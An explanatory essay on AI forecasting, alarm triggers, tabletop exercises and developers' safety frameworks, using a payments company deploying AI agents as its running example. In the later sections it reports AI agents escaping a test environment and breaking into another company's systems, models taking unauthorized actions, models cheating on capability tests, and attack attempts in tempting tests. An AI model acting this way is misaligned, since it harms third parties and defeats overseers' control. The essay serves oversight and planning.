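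Both questions have to cover the same length of use. If both ended on 31 December 2027, delaying would look safer simply because the agents would have run for fewer months.

Forecasters may also assume a reason for the delay. If they think the company would delay only after its talks with the banks collapsed, they could assign a higher risk to the delayed launch even though waiting makes it safer. The question should therefore state the reason for the delay, such as finishing the recall agreements. The company will never learn whether both answers were right, because it can launch on only one of the two dates.

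### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. It finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The researchers gave those answers in 2023, two years before the 2025 publication date.

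The same survey put full automation of labour at 2116. Some of the 69-year gap is reasonable, because companies need time to adopt a technology that already works, but the wording of a question can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all the disagreement.

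Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a strong signal but put little weight on any particular year. They advise planners to use the forecasts to structure scenarios. Governments could prepare for early AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The advice is sensible, but a government still needs some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on preparing.

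They also recommend setting explicit triggers for revisiting a plan. For example, a plan that assumes AGI is far off would need revising if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research. Developers hold the best data on how much of their research AI does, and they may not want to share it. More automation might also be needed just to keep progress at its current speed.

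Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should start before a model is released, based on what it can do in tests. Help for workers can start after jobs are lost and wages fall, but governments have to build the programmes beforehand.

Later in the report, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached near-maximum scores on tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. The warning is compatible with the advice on triggers if people must review the plan when a trigger is met but can still choose how to respond. However, a review with no deadline and no default action is easy to put off. The examination results might have had more effect if someone had been required to respond to them.

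### The record of AI forecasts

Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, argues that AI governance has a forecasting problem. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count. AI experts disagree widely, and the wording of a question affects their answers. Forecasting specialists have not done much better on AI.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

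$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Katzke cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting website Metaculus. The best 2% of forecasters in a US government tournament on world affairs scored the equivalent of about 0.125 in their first year. Treasurers Roundtable gives this as 0.25 because it uses an older version of the scale that doubles every score. Two researchers who defended Metaculus's record on AI still thought AI questions tend to be harder than most.

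Scores on near-term questions haven't settled the larger arguments either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters (people with proven records on other questions) and specialists in subjects such as AI. After months of debate, the specialists still estimated a much higher risk of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

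Forecasters have often underestimated AI test scores. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time, but the forecast was for the best score, so the final answer can't be below 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected fast progress, predicting at least 60% by 2030. Both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests.

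*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It later revised this to about 75%. A change that the scenario fitted into 12 months would have taken about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

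Part of the shortfall may come from too high a starting point. The scenario estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. METR then published a study that found a slowdown, and the writers concluded that their estimate had been too high. As AI Futures Project told a reader, this arguably makes the grade too harsh, because AI's usefulness to programmers did rise during the year.

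Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions, so a planner can't correct AI forecasts by moving every date earlier or later. In its newest revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier, and its forecasters became somewhat more confident. One milestone they forecast is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to run that test, so someone will have to judge when a system would pass it.

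The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer public record. It made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its 48% success rate doesn't show whether the forecasters were good, because a cautious forecaster could score 90% by predicting only what everyone expects. The record would be easier to judge if each prediction had come with a probability.

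### Why a 1% forecast is hard to check

Records like these test forecasts of fairly common events. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance. About three should happen, but there is still about a 5% chance that none does, as in the rule of three.

If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, six or more will happen about 8% of the time. Yet someone who saw six might conclude that the forecaster was complacent, and someone who saw none might conclude that the forecaster was alarmist. Reliably telling a true rate of 1% from one of 2% would take well over a thousand unrelated questions, and nobody has that many about AI disasters. A flaw in one popular model could also make dozens of the events happen together, in which case 300 questions would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of unrelated ones.

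The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gives rare events a small probability from one who calls them impossible. Suppose exactly three of the 300 events happen. A forecaster who said 1% every time scores 0.0099, and one who said zero every time scores 0.0100 (lower is better). The logarithmic score, which some tournaments use, would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to events that happened.

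People round small probabilities down to zero. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, think this is why American agencies did not act on warnings before September 2001 that aircraft could be used as weapons. A frightening scenario can have the opposite effect and make people forget how unlikely it is.

Forecasts of warning signs are easier to check than forecasts of disaster. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and a result of none or 25 would show that something was wrong with the forecasts. But a good record on warning signs doesn't prove that the same person can judge a 1% chance of disaster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes scoring people on short-term questions chosen to bear on the long-term debate. That should make the record more relevant, if people can agree on which questions those are.

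### A trigger for the payments company

Unlike a forecast alone, a trigger obliges someone to act if it specifies what to measure, the level that matters, who is responsible, how quickly they must act, and what happens then. The payments company's automatic check provides a good measure because it catches wrong payments often enough to count. It blocked four in 1,000 trials, so the company expects it to block about 800 a year at full volume, or 15 a week.

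| Part | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | Payments the automatic check blocked in the past week because the account was wrong, counted every Monday at 8 a.m. |
| Threshold | 25 or more |
| Owner | The head of operations, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | 10 a.m. the same day |
| Action | Cut the agents to a tenth of their normal volume until an engineer outside the project has explained the increase |

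The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed warnings. If wrong payments happen at random, the number blocked will vary from week to week even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. The table compares three thresholds.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm in the first week after wrong payments double |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 | 98% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 87% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 58% |

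Cutting the agents to a tenth for two days would cost the company about $50,000 in lost gains. It could afford eight false alarms a year, but by the fifth the head of operations would probably expect the next one to be false too. A threshold of 25 would give about one false alarm every 15 months.

The company's estimate of 15 a week comes from only four blocked payments, so it could easily be wrong. If the true rate is 1% of runs, the check will block about 38 payments a week and the alarm will go off almost every Monday. The company will have to set the threshold again after a month of live use. Someone outside the project should approve the new figure, because a project team under pressure could treat a bad first month as normal.

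A trigger can also use a forecast. The company might decide that agents will lose the power to change bank details if its panel sees more than a 40% chance that three companies will report hidden instructions by April. Such a trigger would act earlier than one based on the reports themselves, but the panel could be wrong, and a member who wanted the launch to go ahead could understate the chance. Page and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in their own method.

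### When the measure stops working

Every measure works only within a certain range, and AI systems can move beyond it quickly. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. By May 2026, METR said any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

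A planner might try to use this measure for RAND's trigger about software projects lasting several weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so the trigger has not gone off if GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11 or 71 hours, but the model is well past the threshold if its horizon is more than 270 hours. People who had adopted the trigger would be arguing about how to count cheating when they needed to decide what to do.

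Tests with a maximum score have a similar problem. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the score of human experts. Many later models have scored in the high 80s. A trigger that required another 15-point gain from GPT-4's score could never have gone off, because only 13.6 points were left. The RAND report recommended FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a test that should last far longer. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026 after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

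Sarma and colleagues suggest writing new questions every month, keeping test sets secret, and using several imperfect indicators instead of one. Whoever writes the trigger should also decide in advance how to count cheating and what to do if the measure fails. The safest rule is to treat an unreadable result as having crossed the threshold. This will cause some false alarms, but it gives developers a reason to fund better tests.

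The payments company's measure could miss scenario 4. The automatic check would block none of the payments to the gang, so the count could stay at 15 a week while $40m left the company. The company therefore needs a second trigger, based on the number of merchants whose bank details change.

Suppose 40 merchants a day normally change their details, and the alarm goes off at 200. The gang in the story changed the details of 16,000 merchants in one evening, which would have set off the alarm almost at once. A gang that knew the threshold could change 150 a day, but it would take about 15 weeks to reach 16,000, giving merchants far more time to complain. A limit of 2,000 changes in any 30 days would restrict the gang to about 800 accounts a month, or $2m.

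### Alarms that come too late

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a measure doubles every D months, an organisation needs L months to prepare, and the danger begins at level H. The trigger then has to go off at or below

$$\frac{H}{2^{L/D}}$$

If the danger level is an 80-hour time horizon on METR's measure and an organisation needs six months to prepare, its trigger depends on how quickly the horizon doubles. The RAND report gives a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019, which puts the trigger at 44 hours. In mid-2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated about four months, which puts it at 28 hours. METR considers its measure unreliable above 16 hours, so in either case the organisation would have to find a better test or start preparing now.

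Reporting delays have the same effect. If merchants take six weeks to notice a missing payment, a trigger based on complaints will fire six weeks late. The company could shorten the delay by phoning a random sample of merchants every day, or shorten its response time by signing the bank agreements before the launch.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. If the company responds to a forecast of attacks by stopping agents from changing bank details, the gang may go elsewhere, and a manager could later cite the quiet year as evidence that the forecasters exaggerated. The company can guard against this by asking for the probability of a theft if it changes nothing, and by recording what it changes. It still can't score that forecast once it has acted, because it won't see what would have happened otherwise.

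A forecast can also help bring about the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's Law, an observation about computer chips that became an industry target. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not match its pace. Forecasts of early AGI could similarly attract money and talented researchers, and a government that publishes one as a warning may encourage the race it is worried about.

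Triggers change behaviour too. If the head of operations loses a bonus whenever blocked payments reach 25, staff may start correcting wrong payments by hand before the check can count them. The count would then fall without the agents becoming any safer. The person in charge of the response should therefore not control the count.

The response can also create a new danger. Montgomery and Nelson cite the argument that American planners focused so heavily on a surprise nuclear attack that they put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. At the payments company, a rule that switched off every agent at the threshold could leave thousands of people unpaid on the last Friday of the month. A criminal who learned of the rule could stop the business at any time by sending in 25 invoices with wrong account numbers. Cutting the volume to a tenth instead limits that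 damage, provided the remaining staff can handle the most urgent payments themselves.

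## Rehearsing the response and keeping to the plan

The payments company has put the head of operations, or a named deputy, in charge of answering its alarms. Nobody has checked whether either of them picks up the phone on a Friday night, or whether the deputy knows how to slow the agents down. A tabletop exercise is a way to find out that takes little effort. The people responsible meet to talk through their response to an invented event, while a facilitator tells them what happens next.

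### Running a tabletop exercise

Players act in their real job roles. The facilitator knows the whole scenario and reveals it in stages, while one or two helpers play everyone outside the company, such as a bank, a journalist or the model's developer. A note-taker records each decision, who made it and how long it took.

With each new event, the players learn only what they would know at that point in the scenario, and they have perhaps ten minutes to decide. If they haven't decided by then, the facilitator continues as if they had done nothing. The review takes place the same day, while people still remember why they hesitated. Like a premortem, it should end with a list of repairs, each with a person responsible and a deadline.

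The scenario should be hard. Sarma and colleagues note that planning for more challenging or inconvenient scenarios often produces tools that also work in milder ones. The payments company therefore chooses scenario 4, the holiday-weekend theft, and plays it on 12 January 2027, three weeks before the launch. The facilitator first announces that a software fault has switched off the limit on changed bank details, so the players can't end the exercise by relying on that limit. The head of operations then has to leave the room, because in the story they are on a long flight.

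| Story time | What the players hear | What they must decide | What the review finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 28 May, 8 p.m. | 200 merchants have changed their bank details today, and the alarm has gone off. | Whether to stop the agents | The deputy may give the order but has no login to carry it out. |
| 9 p.m. | The count has reached 16,000. A large client may be moving its shops to a new bank. | Whether to hold all payments or only those to changed accounts | The system can't pick out accounts that changed recently. |
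| Saturday, 9 a.m. | Payments worth $5m have left. A bank will try to recall them if a director signs a request by noon. | Who signs | Nobody in the room has a director's weekend number. |
| Saturday, 2 p.m. | A payroll client warns that 3,000 people will miss their wages if the agents stay off. | Whether to restart | Nobody has written down what must be true before a restart. |

The third event assumes that the agents ran all night. The facilitator needs another version ready in case the players have stopped them.

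In the story the first payment leaves at midnight, and $40m over three days is about $560,000 an hour. At that rate, the company loses about $1.1m if the deputy finds a working login at 2 a.m. and about $5.6m if everyone waits for the head of operations to land at 10 a.m.

Players will probably disagree about whether to stop the agents first or investigate first. Suppose staff need two hours to find out whether an alarm is real. Stopping the agents for that long costs about $2,300 in lost gains, while leaving them running during the theft costs $1.1m. Stopping first is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is more than about 1 in 500. This calculation leaves out the people whose wages arrive late, and their delay is a good reason to build a way to hold only the payments to recently changed accounts.

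Each repair also needs proof that it has been made. By 22 January the head of engineering gives working logins to the deputy and the engineer on duty, and both test them on a copy of the system. The payments manager rings each bank's weekend number on Saturday 23 January. By 29 January the head of operations writes the conditions for a restart, and a director from outside the project approves them.

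A tabletop exercise tests only what people say they would do. After the launch the company could switch the agents off for an hour on a quiet Sunday, which would cost about $1,100 in lost gains and show whether the remaining staff can handle urgent payments by hand. The next exercise should use a scenario the players haven't seen, because otherwise it will mostly test whether they remember the last one.

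Governments can start rehearsing with a one-sentence scenario, such as Mengesha and colleagues' example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can then ask who would notice if it happened today, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down. The British government already assesses 23 of its response capabilities, and in 2026 a red team, a group that looks for weak points in a plan, challenged that assessment for the first time. The assessment isn't specific to AI, so a good result would not show that officials know whom to contact if a model copied itself in this way.

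### Intelligence Rising

Other exercises explore a possible future instead of testing a written plan. Military planners were already playing through nuclear catastrophes in the 1960s. The game Intelligence Rising applies this approach to a race between governments and technology companies to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

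The game began in 2018 as free role play. Its designers gave it a fixed structure at a five-day workshop in Oxford the following year and later built an online version. Players represent at least four powerful organisations, such as the American and Chinese governments, Microsoft and Baidu. The designers wanted people to explore plausible futures and become more aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

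An independent specialist held structured interviews with the facilitators and identified twelve recurring patterns. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams spied on one another, and the theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Players usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, and deception remained common even after they agreed to slow down. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. In many races, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

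Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. An organisation can therefore ask whether its own plan depends on a rival keeping a promise that nobody can check.

The game can't show how likely any of this is. The designers built a race into the rules, so the players' racing isn't evidence that real governments will race. Even if military action had ended 30 of the 43 games, that figure would only reflect how people act when they play by these rules for an afternoon with nothing of their own to lose. The players also brought their own politics to the game, and even Americans had trouble switching quickly from a president of one party to one of the other.

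The patterns also depend on what three facilitators remembered and chose to emphasise. They became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games. They may have come to understand the danger better, or seeing it repeatedly in the games may have made it feel more likely, as imagining a disaster can. Their account is best used as a source of scenarios, and other methods are better for estimating how often those scenarios would occur.

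### Safety frameworks as contingency plans

Some companies outside the game also praise safety in public and neglect it in private, and AI developers have tried to reassure people by publishing safety frameworks. A safety framework is a contingency plan that commits the developer to stated measures if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues call these if-then commitments. They let a developer decide who will act, and how, without predicting when a model will reach that level. However, developers set very different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

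OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI that improves itself. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and at the Critical level, it must also have them during development. A model reaches Critical for cyber if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

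The framework therefore has a threshold, an owner and an action, like the payments company's trigger. But the plan was incomplete at the Critical level, where the action was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

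The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, the exception had covered only an extreme emergency.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if the model could, roughly, replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and only while the company believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In place of its earlier pledge, it publishes a report on its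 models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

### What happened when events tested the plans

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and reported three cases in which its models had gained access to real systems without permission. Days later, the British institute released the report on its test runs. Meanwhile, OpenAI found that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical cyber level.

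| Step taken in 2026 | Fixed in advance? | Had the company written about such an event? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some model runs and training after the break-in | No | Yes, in outline |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and some training | No | It had described the behaviour, but its policy had no cyber threshold |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls | In outline | Yes |
| OpenAI declares Astra Critical and limits access | The threshold was, the details of access were not | Yes |
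| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Outsiders can't tell | Yes, in outline |

OpenAI improvised its first response. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The main text of OpenAI's framework ties a halt to a model's measured abilities. If safeguards turned out not to work, OpenAI had promised only to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

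Yet OpenAI had imagined something similar. In its 2025 framework, it warned that a model able to get round isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It required protection against misbehaving models when it used them widely inside the company, but the agents escaped during a test. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes that the safeguards on its released products, which were not in use on these agents, would have prevented the break-in.

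Anthropic had a similar gap. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The drive overlooked tests of models, especially those run by outside firms, in which testers had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic suspects two failings, reckless pursuit of a narrow goal and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, and had already described both in documents published with earlier models. But it admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

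Both companies had therefore thought about a model escaping but had put most of their protection elsewhere. A tabletop exercise might have exposed the gap if someone had asked where the models ran with their safeguards off and who was watching, though that question is easier to think of in hindsight. In February, Anthropic had also removed references to cyber operations from its policy without explaining why, as Williams and Freund noted at the time.

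### How closely OpenAI followed its plan for Astra

OpenAI had a written plan for Astra's level of ability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the work that did.

This arguably counts as the promised halt under the framework's wording, because OpenAI had specified new controls and stopped the work that lacked them. A stricter reading would require all development to stop until the company had a complete standard for Critical models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. It had expected to finish an update before it reached this point.

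On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later. Ordinary users got a restricted version, and a small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, but it completed the missing part of its plan in less than four weeks, while preparing to launch the model, and judged the result itself.

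Restricted access can also create problems for customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A deployer such as the payments company should therefore rehearse what it would do if its agents stopped halfway through a batch of payments.

The later withheld release is harder to assess. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find safeguards insufficient and recommend changes before a release, and the dangers it considers include a model's failure to follow instructions. The decision is consistent with that procedure, but managers could have made the same decision without it.

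### Rules for stopping and restarting

After the incidents, OpenAI wrote a rule much closer to a trigger. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. By OpenAI's account, people have to carry out the pause, so the rule needs rehearsal, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could keep going for about an hour, which would cost the payments company $560,000 on its holiday weekend.

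Anthropic's version for its cyber tests acts sooner. A monitoring program blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is safer when the program correctly spots a problem, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. Monitoring also requires extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

A plan also needs a rule for resuming paused work. Anthropic already had some experience with this. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the tasks on which its models learn, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict conditions each team had to meet before returning to product work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused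 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignment alongside the August pauses, but Anthropic dates it to the spring, before the incidents came to light.

It is better to end a pause when set conditions are met than after a fixed number of weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner made this point about OpenAI's pause, arguing that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. A simple repair may take less than two weeks, while a fault nobody understands may take much longer to fix.

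### Binding commitments and competition

A binding commitment is useful when following it would make a company lose its lead, because breaking a public promise would also hurt the company. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. Other developers, many of which copied Anthropic's framework, may weaken theirs without adopting its new reports.

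Anthropic replies that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. This could be true, but it depends on how much risk the pause removes and how much it adds elsewhere. Suppose a pause cuts the yearly chance of a disaster caused by the careful company from 0.5% to 0.2%. If customers and researchers move to a rival and its risk rises from 1% to 1.2%, the total still falls from 1.5% to 1.4%. If the rival's risk rises to 1.4%, the total increases to 1.6%. A two-week pause would probably help a rival very little, but nobody has measured how much a pause changes a rival's behaviour, so the cases for and against pausing both rest on an unknown frequency.

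A second argument for discretion is that if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against this argument, since the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, when that still meant stopping work. By the time it formally declared that the level had been reached, it had also declared its safeguards sufficient, so the declaration disrupted its work much less.

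The events of 2026 don't settle the dispute. Anthropic paused some of its work without a pledge that required it to, which supports discretion. But both companies stopped only part of their work, mostly for weeks, and only after agents had already reached other people's systems. They also paused in the same summer, so neither had to let the other get far ahead. Pausing for a year while a competitor continues would be harder, and Anthropic wrote in its July policy that such a situation had not yet arisen.

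Williams and Freund at first criticized the change, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would keep. That preference is fair if those are the only two choices, but a company can also bind itself where a mistaken stop would do little harm and keep its discretion where one would do a lot. The payments company could give the engineer on duty an unconditional right to stop the agents for two hours, and require a director from outside the project to approve a restart. It could leave the decision on a six-month delay to the board.

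A company can also attach conditions to its exceptions. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards when a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Those conditions are better than a general right to reconsider, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

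Only an outside authority can bind both a company and its competitors. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to check and enforce developers' commitments. Anthropic now calls for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Such a system would weaken the excuse that others won't stop, but it would need a way to tell whether a company had stopped.

### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

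A reviewer should first ask for the version of the plan in force on the day of an incident, with later changes marked. Otherwise a company can add a rule in August and appear to have followed it in July. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, which makes this step easy.

The reviewer should next request the alarm records, including those for alarms that staff dismissed. Each record should show when the alarm went off, when someone answered it and the reason for their decision. Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some warnings about its training environments as false, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. A reviewer who saw only the confirmed problems would have missed these mistaken dismissals. Checking 50 dismissed alarms chosen at random would be a reasonable start.

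The company should also list every place where its models run without the usual safeguards or monitoring, including the premises of outside testers. Both developers' incidents happened in such places, so the company should be suspicious of an empty list.

Test results should be reported with their sample sizes and conditions. After the break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If Astra was tested only 100 times, its true rate of attempted attacks could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. The reviewer should also ask whether Astra could have recognised the test, and whether anyone has tested for a different kind of escape from the last one.

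To check an exercise, the reviewer should look at the list of repairs, with names, dates and proof. The reviewer could pick one repair and ask to see it work, for instance by having the payments company's deputy log in and slow the agents down. To check a restart, the reviewer should compare the date on the written conditions with the date work resumed, because conditions written afterwards will fit whatever the company had already done.

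Finally, the reviewer needs access that the company can't withdraw when the findings are unwelcome. Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents, but its policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request one. The policy lets the reviewer publish criticism and comment on what the company removed from the public version of the report. The payments company could give its insurer the same right before buying insurance.
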